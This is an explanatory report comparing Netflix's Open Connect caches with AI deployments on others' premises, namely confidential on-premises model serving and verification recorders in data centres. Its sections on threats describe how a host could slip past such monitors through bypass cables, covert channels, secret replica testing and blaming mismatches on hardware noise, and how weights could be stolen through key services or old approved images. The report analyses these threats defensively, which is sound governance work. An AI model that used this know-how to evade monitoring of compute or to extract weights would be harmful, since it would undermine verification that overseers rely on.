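# Placing AI compute or monitoring hardware inside facilities that others control

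## Who owns the hardware, who controls the building and what each must trust

Organisations sometimes place their own computers or software in buildings that someone else runs. Netflix keeps servers inside internet providers' networks. In AI, the practice takes two main forms. A developer may let a customer run its model on a machine in the customer's building, and an auditor may want recording devices inside a data centre whose operator it is checking. Both involve two parties that do not fully trust each other. The *host* controls the building, the power and the network. The *owner* is the party whose hardware or software is installed there, regardless of who holds legal title to the machine.

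Vendors already sell models for use on customers' premises. Amazon Web Services is making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside customers' data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page names Dell and SpaceXAI as users of the chip maker's technology for protecting models on business premises. The cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that Google's Gemini models can run in Cirrascale's data centres rather than Google's.

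The auditor's recorder is still mostly a proposal. Two long studies of how states could verify agreements on AI, both published in July 2025, propose putting purpose-built devices in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware there and using a neutral data centre to check the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, two of which use separate devices: taps on network cables, and sensors for quantities such as power use. Separate devices are attractive because they could be ready sooner. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough machines, whereas Harack and colleagues think separate devices might need only several months of focused work. That looks optimistic, since Baker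 and colleagues note that small error margins could require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

### Two installations

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patients' records with a proprietary language model but will not send them to an outside cloud. Hospitals do run language models on their own premises; *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026) surveyed users at a German university hospital. But the developer of this proprietary model will not hand over its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

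NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this situation. The model's weights arrive encrypted at the customer's server, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after the server has proved which hardware and software it is running. The model then runs inside protected memory, and the developer receives neither the questions nor the answers. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a three-way trust problem in which the model's owner fears theft, the data's owner fears leaks, and whoever runs the machines fears malicious code in the software they have let in. A hospital with its own server room fears both leaks and malicious code.

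Suppose two governments have agreed to deploy large AI systems only after certain tests. One runs a data centre, and the other wants evidence that the machines there did only the work their operator declared. Researchers call the host the *prover* and the party relying on the evidence the *verifier*. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device computes short fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. The host keeps the traffic itself, and the verifier can later demand a sample of it for checking in a protected facility.

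| | Developer's model in a hospital | Auditor's recorder in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The developer owns the model; the hospital or a supplier may own the server | The verifier, though in some designs each side supplies parts |
| Who can touch it | The hospital's technicians and contractors, every day | The host's staff, every day; the verifier's inspectors, on visits |
| Who can change its software | The developer sets the approved version; the hospital runs the system beneath it | Ideally nobody after installation |
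| Who reads its output | The hospital's staff | The verifier reads fingerprints; the host checks a copy |
| What the host fears | Leaks of patient data; malicious code on its machines | Theft of models, code and customer data; sabotage |
| What the owner fears | Theft of the weights | Undeclared work; forged or incomplete records |

The two cases differ in whose secrets are at risk. In the hospital, the owner has put something valuable in the box and wants to keep the host from reading it. The recorder holds little that its owner would mind losing, except perhaps a signing key. The verifier needs the recorder to report accurately, and the valuable secrets passing through it belong to the host.

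### Why physical control is the common difficulty

The host can open the case, attach probes to the circuit board, swap a part or reroute a cable while nobody from the owner's side is in the room. An attacker may therefore have physical access to the machine, whereas most computer security assumes one who connects over a network.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protections that should stop an administrator from reading the AI model's memory and a thief from copying readable weights off a disk. The document states that they do not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through physical traces such as timing or power use. The operator can also switch the machine off or cut its network connection.

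The recorder also depends on someone physically monitoring the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume this happens but leave others to work out how. Without that monitoring, the host could run a second cable past the recorder, or send signals by radio, over the power line or through heat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on a design of this kind, points out that a state could also build a replica of the installation, test attacks on it in secret and use only the reliable ones. The draft sees some protection in the fact that an attacker would have to defeat every layer of defence at once, on every attempt, but it still concludes that cameras, sensors or guards will be necessary for the foreseeable future.

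A hospital that cuts the power to the device loses its own service, and the developer's weights stay encrypted on the disk. If a data centre cuts the power to the recorder, the verifier will notice that the fingerprints have stopped. A dishonest host therefore has to keep the recorder running and make it produce plausible false output, which is much harder than switching it off.

The verifier and the developer also need different levels of protection. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that an intrusion leaves a trace, as with the equipment of international nuclear inspectors, and that nobody should expect it to be tamper-proof. That standard is sensible for a recorder, because a verifier who finds a broken seal can still act on it. It helps the developer less, because a broken seal only confirms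 the loss once someone has copied the weights. A machine that holds weights must therefore also be *tamper-responsive*, erasing its secrets or disabling itself when someone opens it.

### The basic concepts

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data unreadable to the machine's operator, even while the processor is using them. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a cable, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can work on them, and an administrator with full privileges could normally copy them at that point. With a trusted execution environment, a hospital technician who copies the server's memory while the model is summarising a record should get neither the weights nor the record in readable form.

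*Attestation* is a chip's signed statement of which hardware and software are running. The chip signs it with a secret key, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Suppose someone at the hospital replaces the model-serving program with a version that writes the weights to a disk. The attestation includes a measurement of the loaded software, which no longer matches the approved one, so the key service does not release the decryption key. This protection depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), which describes a standard from the security company OPAQUE, notes that if an attacker extracts the key, signatures made with it look exactly like authorised ones.

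A *hash commitment* is a short fingerprint of data that reveals nothing useful about the data but can later show whether anyone changed them. Suppose a host computes the fingerprint of one day's log, a string of 64 characters, and gives it to the verifier. Three months later, the host submits the log for checking. Whoever checks it computes the fingerprint again, and if the host has altered even a comma, the two strings will not match. However, the fingerprint does not protect data that are short or predictable enough to guess, because the verifier can test its guesses against it. A match also shows only that the log has not changed since the commitment, so a log that was false from the start will still match.

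A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable for recording or analysis, addresses that second catch. With a tap, the fingerprints come from the traffic itself, so they do not depend on the host's account of it. On a fibre-optic cable, the copying can be done by a *passive optical splitter*, a component without electronics that sends part of the light to a second reader.

A tap's location determines what it captures. *North-south* traffic runs between a data centre and the outside world, as when a customer's question comes in and the model's answer goes out. *East-west* traffic runs between machines inside the data centre, as when thousands of chips exchange intermediate results while training a model together. Cankaya and colleagues put their device on the north-south links, where it would make the results of a secret computation hard to get out of the building but would not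 directly stop the computation itself. Taps between individual chips would capture far more, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips.

A *covert channel* is a hidden way to send information past a monitor. A sender might spell out a message in the second letter of every word of an innocent text, or send data packets with short gaps for zeros and long gaps for ones. The host could use one to send results out past the recorder, and a rigged recorder could leak the host's secrets to the verifier through the timing of its fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit of hidden information is probably futile, so they aim to make the channels too narrow to carry anything important.

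The last concept describes a party's behaviour. Cryptographers commonly distinguish three kinds of adversary, which *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) sets out: a semi-honest one follows the rules but tries to learn what it can, a malicious one breaks them in any way it likes, and a *covert adversary* is able to do the same but will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The idea comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In the form that the *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* draft gives it, cheating does not pay when

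p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. If getting caught costs ten times what cheating would bring in, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

This makes checking much less work, because the verifier can check a sample of the records. If a host has misreported a fraction f of its records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

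The calculation assumes that anyone who finds a false record can tell it is false. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that this can fail because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same computation, which lets a cheat blame a mismatch on noise. The covert adversary model suits a state that wants to remain in a treaty and would have to cheat repeatedly to gain much, but it fits the theft of weights poorly, since one success is permanent and may well be worth a lawsuit.

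### Four questions that the word "secure" runs together

The parties need to know whether the device is genuine, whether it runs the agreed software, whether it captures everything it should, and whether it reveals more than they agreed to. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and the methods for answering them have little in common.

Attestation can show whether a device is genuine, at least to parties who trust the manufacturer. Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of a chip that proves to an outsider that it is a real NVIDIA product with the latest security updates. That may be enough for a developer and a hospital, but probably not for two rival states, because a genuine chip can contain a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*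 (2025) raises this worry even about a jointly built data centre, where both sides would need to trust every firm in the supply chain.

A genuine chip can run the wrong program, so Aarne treats proving which code is running as a further step, which trusted execution environments make possible. Attestation confirms only that the running program is the one the parties approved, so if the hospital approves software that logs every patient's question, that software will pass. NVIDIA accordingly says that its technology does not protect against malicious software from the model's provider or logging by the application itself. It suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed and measured versions without unrestricted access to each other's source code, but that code handling customers' data may still need source review or an outside audit.

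Whether a recorder covers all the traffic depends mainly on the building's cables and walls. A genuine recorder running correct software is of little use if it is connected to only one of two cables, and a signature from its chip can't show that the other cable exists. Someone has to inspect the building and then keep watch on it. The developer in the hospital case can mostly ignore this problem, since its machine only has to answer the requests that reach it.

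Better coverage makes secrets harder to protect, because a recorder that captures everything also handles everything the host wants to keep secret. Cankaya and colleagues address this by letting only fingerprints leave the device and by fitting a splitter to the outgoing fibre, which gives the host its own copy of the traffic to check that nothing else is going out. In the hospital, data could leak through any outside connection the server keeps, such as one for fetching its decryption key. NVIDIA gives the data owner control of outgoing traffic, logs and log retention, so the hospital must decide what may leave the server room.

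## How content providers place servers inside internet networks

Since 2011, Netflix has put its own servers inside internet providers' networks through its Open Connect programme. The servers hold copies of films and series close to viewers, so that each stream does not have to cross an ocean. Engineers call such a server a *cache* and a network of them a content delivery network. Google and Meta do the same, but Netflix's programme is the easiest to follow in detail because Netflix publishes its installation guides. The internet provider acts as the host and Netflix as the owner, although the provider usually holds legal title to the machine.

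Netflix's *Open Connect*, a post for the programme's tenth anniversary, reports 18,000 servers in 6,000 locations across 175 countries. Some are inside individual internet providers' networks, and others are at internet exchange points, buildings where many networks connect to one another. Scott (2026), in *Netflix–Warner Bros*, also gives a total of more than 18,000, which may repeat the older figure. The programme's home page, also titled *Open Connect*, mentions over a thousand partner providers.

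Under the terms in Netflix's *Open Connect Overview*, Netflix supplies the server free of charge, and the provider supplies space, power and a network connection. The provider benefits because it no longer has to carry the same popular series over long-distance links for each viewer. Netflix's *A cooperative approach to content delivery* (2021) estimates that host providers saved about $1.2 billion in 2020. The estimate multiplies the volume of traffic by the distance it would have travelled and the price of long-haul capacity. It assumes that providers would otherwise fetch everything from a handful of cloud regions, which inflates the saving, because a provider without its own server can often collect Netflix's traffic at an exchange point. Netflix also had a motive to make the figure large, since the paper argues against letting providers charge content companies for traffic. Still, a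 thousand providers give up rack space and electricity to host the servers, which suggests that they save something.

### From application to live traffic

Suppose a regional provider applies for one server, which Netflix calls an Open Connect Appliance. Netflix first checks how much of its traffic goes to the provider's customers, and generally answers within 10 business days. Netflix (2022) used to ask for a peak of at least 5 gigabits per second at each site, enough for a thousand streams of 5 megabits per second. It has since dropped the fixed threshold and judges case by case whether an appliance would take over enough traffic. The site also has to meet several conditions:

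| Condition | Current figure for each appliance |
|---|---|
| Power | 350–700 watts, depending on the model and its load |
| Network ports | One or two 100-gigabit optical ports, or two to six 10-gigabit ones |
| Incoming capacity for updates | 1.2 gigabits per second |
| Room temperature | Up to 26°C, and up to 40°C for very short periods |
| Installation | Within 10 business days of delivery, or as soon as possible after that |
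| Connection to Netflix's control system in Amazon's cloud | Permanent; the appliance stops serving viewers without it |

Netflix's *Open Connect Appliances* lists two current models. The larger one delivers about 200 gigabits per second, stores up to 120 terabytes and draws about 400 watts at its peak. The smaller one, for smaller providers and emerging markets, delivers about 80 gigabits per second, stores up to 60 terabytes and draws about 250 watts. An older version of the large model drew about 650 watts to deliver 96 gigabits per second, so the power per gigabit has fallen by roughly 70%.

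Lawyers for both sides then complete the agreements, and the provider fills in a site survey. The survey, described in Netflix's *Shipping and Receiving OCAs*, includes addresses, network settings and the types of rack, power supply and optical connector. Netflix allows one to two weeks to configure the appliance to match and load it with content for the region, and about another week for shipping. Loading the disks beforehand saves a lot of time, because sending 120 terabytes over the network at the 1.2 gigabits per second in the table would take more than nine days of continuous transfer.

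Netflix has the internet provider install the machine, which weighs 45 to 57 kilograms. Following Netflix's *Racking and Physical Installation of OCAs*, the provider's staff unpack it, fix it in a rack, connect the fibre and power supplies that came with it, and switch it on. They then link it to their nearest router, and it starts to download any catalogue changes made since it left Netflix. The download generally takes two days, or longer if the machine has been in storage.

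Netflix tests the newly installed appliance remotely. Its 2022 guide lists checks of the light levels in the fibres, network errors, the power supplies, the clock and download speed, as well as whether Netflix can log in from outside. Netflix repeats the checks about once a day until the appliance passes them all. The appliance then serves some test traffic, and Netflix switches it to live if the volume is about what Netflix and the network operator predicted.

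When a viewer presses play, Netflix's software in Amazon's cloud checks the account and the licence, picks several appliances that hold the film and sends their addresses to the viewer's device. The device then fetches the video from one of them. The appliances download new content during a daily 12-hour window that normally starts at 2 a.m., and a large appliance can take in up to 6.5 terabytes in that time. Routine software updates happen in the same window. Netflix sends the operating system, web server and control code as a single image, and the appliance goes back to the previous image if the new one fails to load. The internet provider gets emails when an update starts and when it ends, but normally doesn't need to do anything.

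Repairs also require little from the provider. If a disk fails, the appliance keeps running without it. Netflix asks providers to replace only power supplies and optical connectors, never disks, memory or fans. Two to three hours before planned maintenance, the provider stops new viewers from reaching the appliance so that current viewers can finish what they are watching. If an appliance degrades too far, Netflix normally ships a replacement loaded with content within three business days, although preparing content for some regions can take about ten. Netflix tells providers that are replacing old appliances, and have room for both, to keep the old ones running until the new ones are serving viewers.

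Netflix usually asks the internet provider to scrap a failed appliance locally. If Netflix wants the machine back, it pays for shipping, but the replacement carries no live traffic until the provider submits the return form. This penalty works only because the provider wants the replacement in service.

### How the provider controls routing

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and neighbouring networks send them the traffic for those blocks. Internet providers also use BGP announcements to choose which customers a Netflix Open Connect appliance serves. The appliance serves only customers whose addresses are in the blocks the provider announces to it, and it sends the list of blocks to Netflix's control system about every five minutes.

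If several appliances could serve a viewer, Netflix prefers the one that received the most specific announcement, meaning the smallest block of addresses that contains the viewer's. It breaks ties by the number of networks on the path, then by a preference value that the provider can set, and finally by distance. Suppose a provider announces a block of 1,024 addresses to the appliance inside its network but announces 256 of them separately at an exchange point. The second announcement is more specific, so customers at those 256 addresses will get their films from outside the network even if the appliance inside it is idle. Netflix advises partners on how to avoid doing this by accident, but a provider could also do it on purpose to move viewers to another site.

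Netflix strongly recommends that the internet provider not filter traffic to or from its appliance. A provider that insists on filtering must still let the appliance send traffic to any address and port. It must also allow incoming connections from any address on a short list of ports, including 22 for remote login, 80 and 443 for web traffic, and 179 for BGP. Netflix can change this list without notice.

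### Title, login and theft

In a talk to network engineers in Hong Kong, Netflix (2015) listed a software licence agreement and a transfer of hardware ownership among the steps for a new partner. According to Netflix's 2021 briefing paper, the internet provider takes full ownership and control of the equipment in most cases, while Netflix keeps title to its servers at exchange points and pays for their space and power. The arrangement still seems to apply, since under today's return terms Netflix acquires title only when the appliance reaches its repair facility in the United States, which implies that the provider holds title until then.

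The term "full control" doesn't fit well, because Netflix manages the machine's software from outside. An earlier version of Netflix's *Open Connect Appliances* ruled out any login by internet providers or third parties. The current version drops that sentence and promises restricted access to management interfaces. The new wording is more accurate, because Netflix's *OCA Triage Guide* tells the provider's staff to connect a keyboard and monitor to a faulty appliance, log in, and check or change its network settings. Netflix's engineers work remotely, and on some newer models they can also troubleshoot through a separate management connection.

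Netflix's published security measures mostly concern attacks over the network. The appliance runs the open-source operating system FreeBSD and the web server NGINX, and Netflix gets advance notice of vulnerabilities in the software it uses. Netflix gives each service minimal privileges and monitors the running software for abnormal activity. In the earlier version of the page, Netflix said routine updates were about five weeks apart and promised that it could roll out an urgent fix within an hour. Neither version lists seals, tamper sensors or attestation.

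The appliances need them less because a thief would mainly get video files. According to Netflix, the appliances hold no viewing histories, members' details or information for digital rights management, the system that controls who may play a film.

Netflix's partner guides do not include a plan for a stolen appliance, and the closest procedure is the one for retiring an old appliance. Netflix normally wipes the disks remotely while the machine is still online, and the provider then scraps it. If the machine is already offline, Netflix marks it as retired, which bars it from serving viewers or connecting to the control system again. Marking a stolen appliance as retired would cut it off in the same way, but would not erase the data on its disks.

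Some retired appliances end up with people who are curious about what is inside. PC Perspective's *Behind The Curtain Of Netflix In 2013* (2022) describes one that an internet provider's employee wrote about on Reddit. It contained a standard Supermicro motherboard, an Intel Xeon processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, much like an ordinary server. That design was sensible for films but would not be suitable for model weights.

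### Google, Meta and the Open Caching standard

Google and Meta offer providers much the same arrangement. The company supplies the server, and the provider houses it, powers it and sends a BGP list of the addresses it should serve. Netflix can load most titles onto its servers overnight because its catalogue is limited and demand is predictable, whereas many other companies store a file only after somebody has requested it. YouTube probably has little alternative because its catalogue is so large.

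Outsiders can count these caches because most use encrypted web connections, for which a server presents a certificate naming its operator. A server with a Google certificate at an address outside Google's own ranges is therefore probably a Google cache in somebody else's network. *Seven years in the life of Hypergiants' off-nets* used public scans of these certificates and found that the number of host networks tripled between 2013 and 2021, to about 4,500. The number hosting Google caches grew from 1,044 to more than 3,810, according to a 2021 summary with the same title by APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific.

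APNIC's *Hypergiants are increasingly serving more content via local IPv6 networks* (2024) later covered 14 companies and found more than 6,000 networks hosting their servers. *Mapping major CDNs across the globe* (Bhatia, 2026) counted Google caches in 215 countries and territories as of June 2026, Meta caches in 204, Netflix caches in 181 and caches from the delivery company Akamai in 146.

In 2021, more than 60% of the internet providers that hosted a cache from Google, Netflix, Meta or Akamai hosted caches from at least two of the four, often in the same facility. A power failure or an attack on that building could therefore disable the local copies of several major services together. Their traffic would then shift to more distant servers, possibly over the same links, and congestion there would also slow down services that had no cache in the building. Each company's failover plan may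 look adequate until the others need the same capacity. AI devices from different owners would have a similar problem if they shared a room and a power supply.

Open Caching gives the host more control than any of these programmes. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Open Cache Solution Functional Requirements* (2016) describes a cache that the internet provider deploys and owns and that several content companies share. The provider runs a controller that tracks where its caches are, what they can do and which subscribers they serve. A content company or its delivery network runs its own controller, which requests capacity from the provider's. The cache must keep each company's content and permissions separate and check that stored files are still current. If the cache is full or faulty, it must send viewers back to the company's usual delivery network.

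| | Netflix appliance in a provider's network | Open Caching node |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the machine | Netflix | The internet provider |
| Who holds title | Usually the internet provider | The internet provider |
| Who manages the software | Netflix | The internet provider |
| Whose content it stores | Netflix's | Several companies' |
| How viewers reach it | Netflix chooses, within the addresses the provider announces | The two controllers arrange it between them |
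| Who reports what it delivered | Netflix's software on the appliance | The provider's machine |

A content company gives up much of its control under Open Caching, as some already do when they buy delivery from outside firms. HBO Max uses shared networks from Akamai, Amazon and Fastly, and Scott notes that it manages its content there only through those vendors. A hospital that buys its own server to run a developer's model is in a similar position to the internet provider in Open Caching, which is why the developer needs attestation.

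### How well the comparison with AI holds

Much of Netflix's routine would suit the hospital. A developer could send a survey form, configure a server in advance and let the hospital's technicians install it. It could then keep real patients' records off the server until it had passed remote checks. The developer should probably not ship loaded disks as Netflix does, at least not in readable form, because couriers and customs officers would have access to the weights. The hospital would be less likely to accept Netflix's network terms, which include unfiltered traffic and a permanent remote login. An internet provider can tolerate these on a machine that serves films, but a hospital would want to restrict both on one that reads medical records. Its contract with the developer would also have to settle who approves updates.

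The hospital has a similar incentive to look after the hardware, since it wants a working model just as the internet provider wants a working cache. The host of an auditor's recorder in an AI data centre lacks this incentive because the recorder saves it nothing. Its reason to look after the recorder has to come from outside, perhaps from a treaty or from customers who insist on verification. Netflix can penalise a careless host by keeping a replacement out of service, but a verifier that did the same would help a dishonest host avoid monitoring.

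Netflix can lose an appliance without much trouble. It typically gives each viewer's device a list of three or more sources, and two appliances at the same site both hold the most popular titles. If every appliance in a provider's network fails, viewers get their films from an exchange point. A hospital could get similar protection from a second server. Losing a recorder is harder to repair, because a replacement that arrives three days later cannot recover the traffic it missed. A 100-gigabit link can carry a two-terabyte model, which is a trillion parameters at two bytes each, out of the building in under three minutes. The verifier would need a second recorder on every link, or a rule that the link shuts down when its recorder fails. Netflix's appliance already follows a similar rule and stops serving when it loses contact with the control system. But when a passive optical splitter feeds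 the recorder, traffic keeps flowing after the recorder fails.

The comparison with AI hardware is also weak because Netflix's servers hold little that is secret. Netflix sends the same films to millions of households, so a thief who stole a server would get little that a subscription doesn't provide. Netflix does put new releases on local servers before they premiere, but these only need to stay secret until then, while model weights can stay valuable for much longer.

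The biggest difference between Netflix's Open Connect servers and a recorder is that Netflix lets the host network decide which traffic reaches the machine. This arrangement benefits both sides, and a host that steers viewers elsewhere mostly costs itself money. A recorder, however, couldn't do its job if the host could route traffic around it. Netflix's experience with thousands of installations therefore provides very little evidence about whether a recorder could capture everything it should.

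Netflix also does not need its appliances to produce evidence against the internet providers that host them. It relies on the appliances for reports about their health and traffic, but it also collects playback data, and a provider has little to gain from faking either. Open Caching is somewhat closer to the verifier's problem, because the provider's own machine supplies the logs and billing information, and a provider might profit from inflating them. Even then, a content company could compare the logs with what its viewers' devices received. The verifier of an AI data centre cannot make a similar comparison, because whoever receives the results of a secret computation has a strong reason to hide it.

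## Running a developer's model on hardware in a customer's facility

Model weights, unlike Netflix's films, need protection from the host as well as from couriers. The protection that encrypted delivery provides depends on who holds the decryption key and what checks the server must pass to receive it.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes three roles in a confidential inference system. The model owner has the weights, the data owner supplies the questions and receives the answers, and the service provider runs the machines. In a public cloud, these roles often belong to three organisations. A hospital that runs the model in its own server room is both data owner and service provider, so the party that would gain most from a free copy of the model also controls the power, the network and physical access to the machines.

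Cryptographers have a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs (an AI security company) and Anthropic consider it too immature for large models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and the aim is to make that place small and hard to get into.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, relies on a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software on a physical one, and a confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment.

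The developer builds the disk image for this machine. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the program that runs the model, a program that collects attestation evidence, supporting software for the graphics processors (GPUs) and very little else. It allows no remote login. The developer encrypts the weights, writes a policy stating which hardware and software may receive the decryption key, and gives both the key and the policy to a key service. The customer's technicians set up the server, switch its GPUs into confidential mode and launch the image.

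The remaining steps, as set out in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, need nobody in the room:

1. A verifier sends the virtual machine a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs, adds measurements of its own software, and ties everything to the nonce. A recording of an earlier, honest answer is therefore useless.
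3. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It refuses unexpected firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware), disabled security features, revoked certificates and unapproved software.
4. The key service checks who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the key over an encrypted channel.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting questions.

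The host relays the message containing the key that decrypts the model's weights, so it must not be able to read that key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The key service then encrypts the weights' key so that only the matching private key, which never leaves protected memory, can decrypt it. If the evidence did not include the public key, a host could forward genuine evidence from one machine and obtain the weights' key on another.

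The weights also have to get from the main processor to the GPUs, which are separate chips. On NVIDIA's B200, they cross in encrypted form through a shared staging area, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. All this encryption apparently slows the model only a little. In the best case from NVIDIA's own benchmarks, protected models ran at 98% of their normal speed.

| Stage | What the developer can see | What the customer can see |
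|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Weights, software and release policy | Signed measurements; source code only if the developer agrees |
| Delivery and storage | Its own copy | Encrypted files |
| Launch | Nothing until the evidence arrives | Hardware, firmware, settings and launch messages |
| Attestation | The evidence and the result, if it runs the verifier or receives its records | The result and the reason for any refusal |
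| Key release | Which machine asked, with which software, and when, if it receives the key service's log | The same events, but not the key |
| Answering questions | Neither questions nor answers | Questions, answers, speed, load and errors, but not the weights |

A developer that cannot see the questions cannot detect misuse in them. When a model runs in the developer's own cloud, staff can look for customers who are writing malware or collecting answers in bulk to train an imitation. In the hospital, the developer would have to rely on the contract or on filters inside the image. Attestation helps protect the filters, because a customer who removed one would change the measurement and lose access to the key at the next start. But the developer would not know how well the filters were working.

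Strict measurements also make maintenance awkward. A change to the operating system's core, a driver or the relevant settings produces a new measurement, and the key service withholds the key until someone approves that measurement. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the customer's operators restart or replace the virtual machine to restore service in an emergency, but emergency access gives them no keys. A hospital that installs an urgent firmware update on a Friday night could be without its model until the developer approves the new measurement. The two sides would do better to test and approve updates in advance.

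NVIDIA also documents a simpler arrangement for AI companies that run dedicated machines on someone else's premises. The AI company controls all the software on the machine, including the host operating system, and the building's owner stays outside the protected part. NVIDIA notes that the AI company's own administrators are still trusted. This arrangement would suit a developer renting space, but probably not a hospital that wants to manage its own servers.

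### Where the key service stands

The design moves much of the risk from the weights to their key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

The most convenient place to run the key service is the model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the model. However, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login there can find the encrypted weights, edit the policy for releasing the key, and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the model owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write software to check attestations, which is easy to get wrong. The key service can also run inside the protected environment itself. The key then never leaves that environment, but some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service may have to stay on all the time.

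In NVIDIA's flow, the developer loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises, which suits a site with no internet connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against a closely related arrangement, in which someone other than the model owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it, because that party can technically decrypt the weights. NVIDIA says the developer should control the key policy even where the customer controls the machines. This probably requires a *hardware security module*, a hardened device built to hold keys, since an ordinary server in the customer's rack would have the same weakness as the server it protects. A small device that holds one key is at least easier to harden than a server with eight GPUs.

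The location also affects how quickly a developer can withdraw the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes an emergency stop for key release. This prevents the model from starting again, but a machine that already has the weights in memory can presumably keep running until somebody restarts it.

An approved image also becomes a risk once someone finds a flaw in it. If the developer leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can launch the old version, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw. The developer therefore has to remove the old measurement promptly, and at a disconnected site someone has to carry the new list into the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs loading, at least for high-risk models. This would give an attacker fewer chances, but after every unplanned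 restart the hospital would have to wait for somebody to connect the service.

### Gemini and its competitors on customers' premises

Google's Gemini is the clearest commercial example. Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that the model would run on Google Distributed Cloud, Google's product for running its cloud software in other organisations' buildings. Installations range from one server to hundreds of racks and can run with or without an outside connection. Customers can buy the NVIDIA hardware from Google or elsewhere. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users.

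In April 2026, Cirrascale began previewing a version of Google's Gemini that fits on a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, which can sit in the customer's building or one of Cirrascale's. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, explained the terms in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the server, not Google. Customers never share a server, and they pay per user, per unit of text or a flat rate per server. Cirrascale gets the server from Dell and installs Google's software and the model, according to Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026). The article gave late June or early July as the planned date for general availability.

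Driggers said that the model exists only in the server's volatile memory, so it is lost when the power goes off. By default, users' questions also disappear when their session ends. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, by contrast, the encrypted weights can stay on disk, and the machine goes through attestation again after a restart. Driggers did not say how a disconnected appliance gets its model back after an ordinary power cut. If no encrypted copy stays on site, someone has to bring or send a new one, and a hospital would want to know how long that takes.

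Losing the network connection matters much less, since the appliance can work without one. It needs a connection to load a new version of Gemini, and a private line to Google is enough. For customers that never allow outside connections, Cirrascale unplugs and wipes the old server and delivers another with the new version. Netflix replaces failed appliances in much the same way, but these customers would need a delivery for every model update.

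Driggers also said that a violation of the confidential computing rules switches the server off and leaves a marker, and that the machine must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat took this to mean that even someone in physical possession of the server could not access the model. That is a stronger claim than NVIDIA makes for its reference architecture, whose protections exclude physical attacks. The appliance may well have extra defences, but Driggers did not describe how it detects an intrusion, only what happens afterwards.

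Other companies can act as the service provider. Google began offering Gemini for local data centres in India in July 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). The telecoms company Airtel sells a disconnected version of Google's cloud there. Airtel's own teams manage it on site, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, so the customer has a third party's staff in the server room.

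When Google announced its plans in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported on-premises use of its own latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. By 2026, Amazon Web Services was offering models from both companies inside customers' data centres, Business Quarter reported.

A product described as "on premises" may still run the model in the cloud. TechTarget noted that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models could put the interface close to a customer's data while the model stayed in the cloud. Driggers, who was selling a competing product, made a similar complaint about Microsoft's and Amazon's products in April 2026. A hospital should ask where the weights are, because patients' records have to leave its building if the weights are elsewhere. Keeping the weights in the hospital avoids this, but the developer then has to worry about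 theft.

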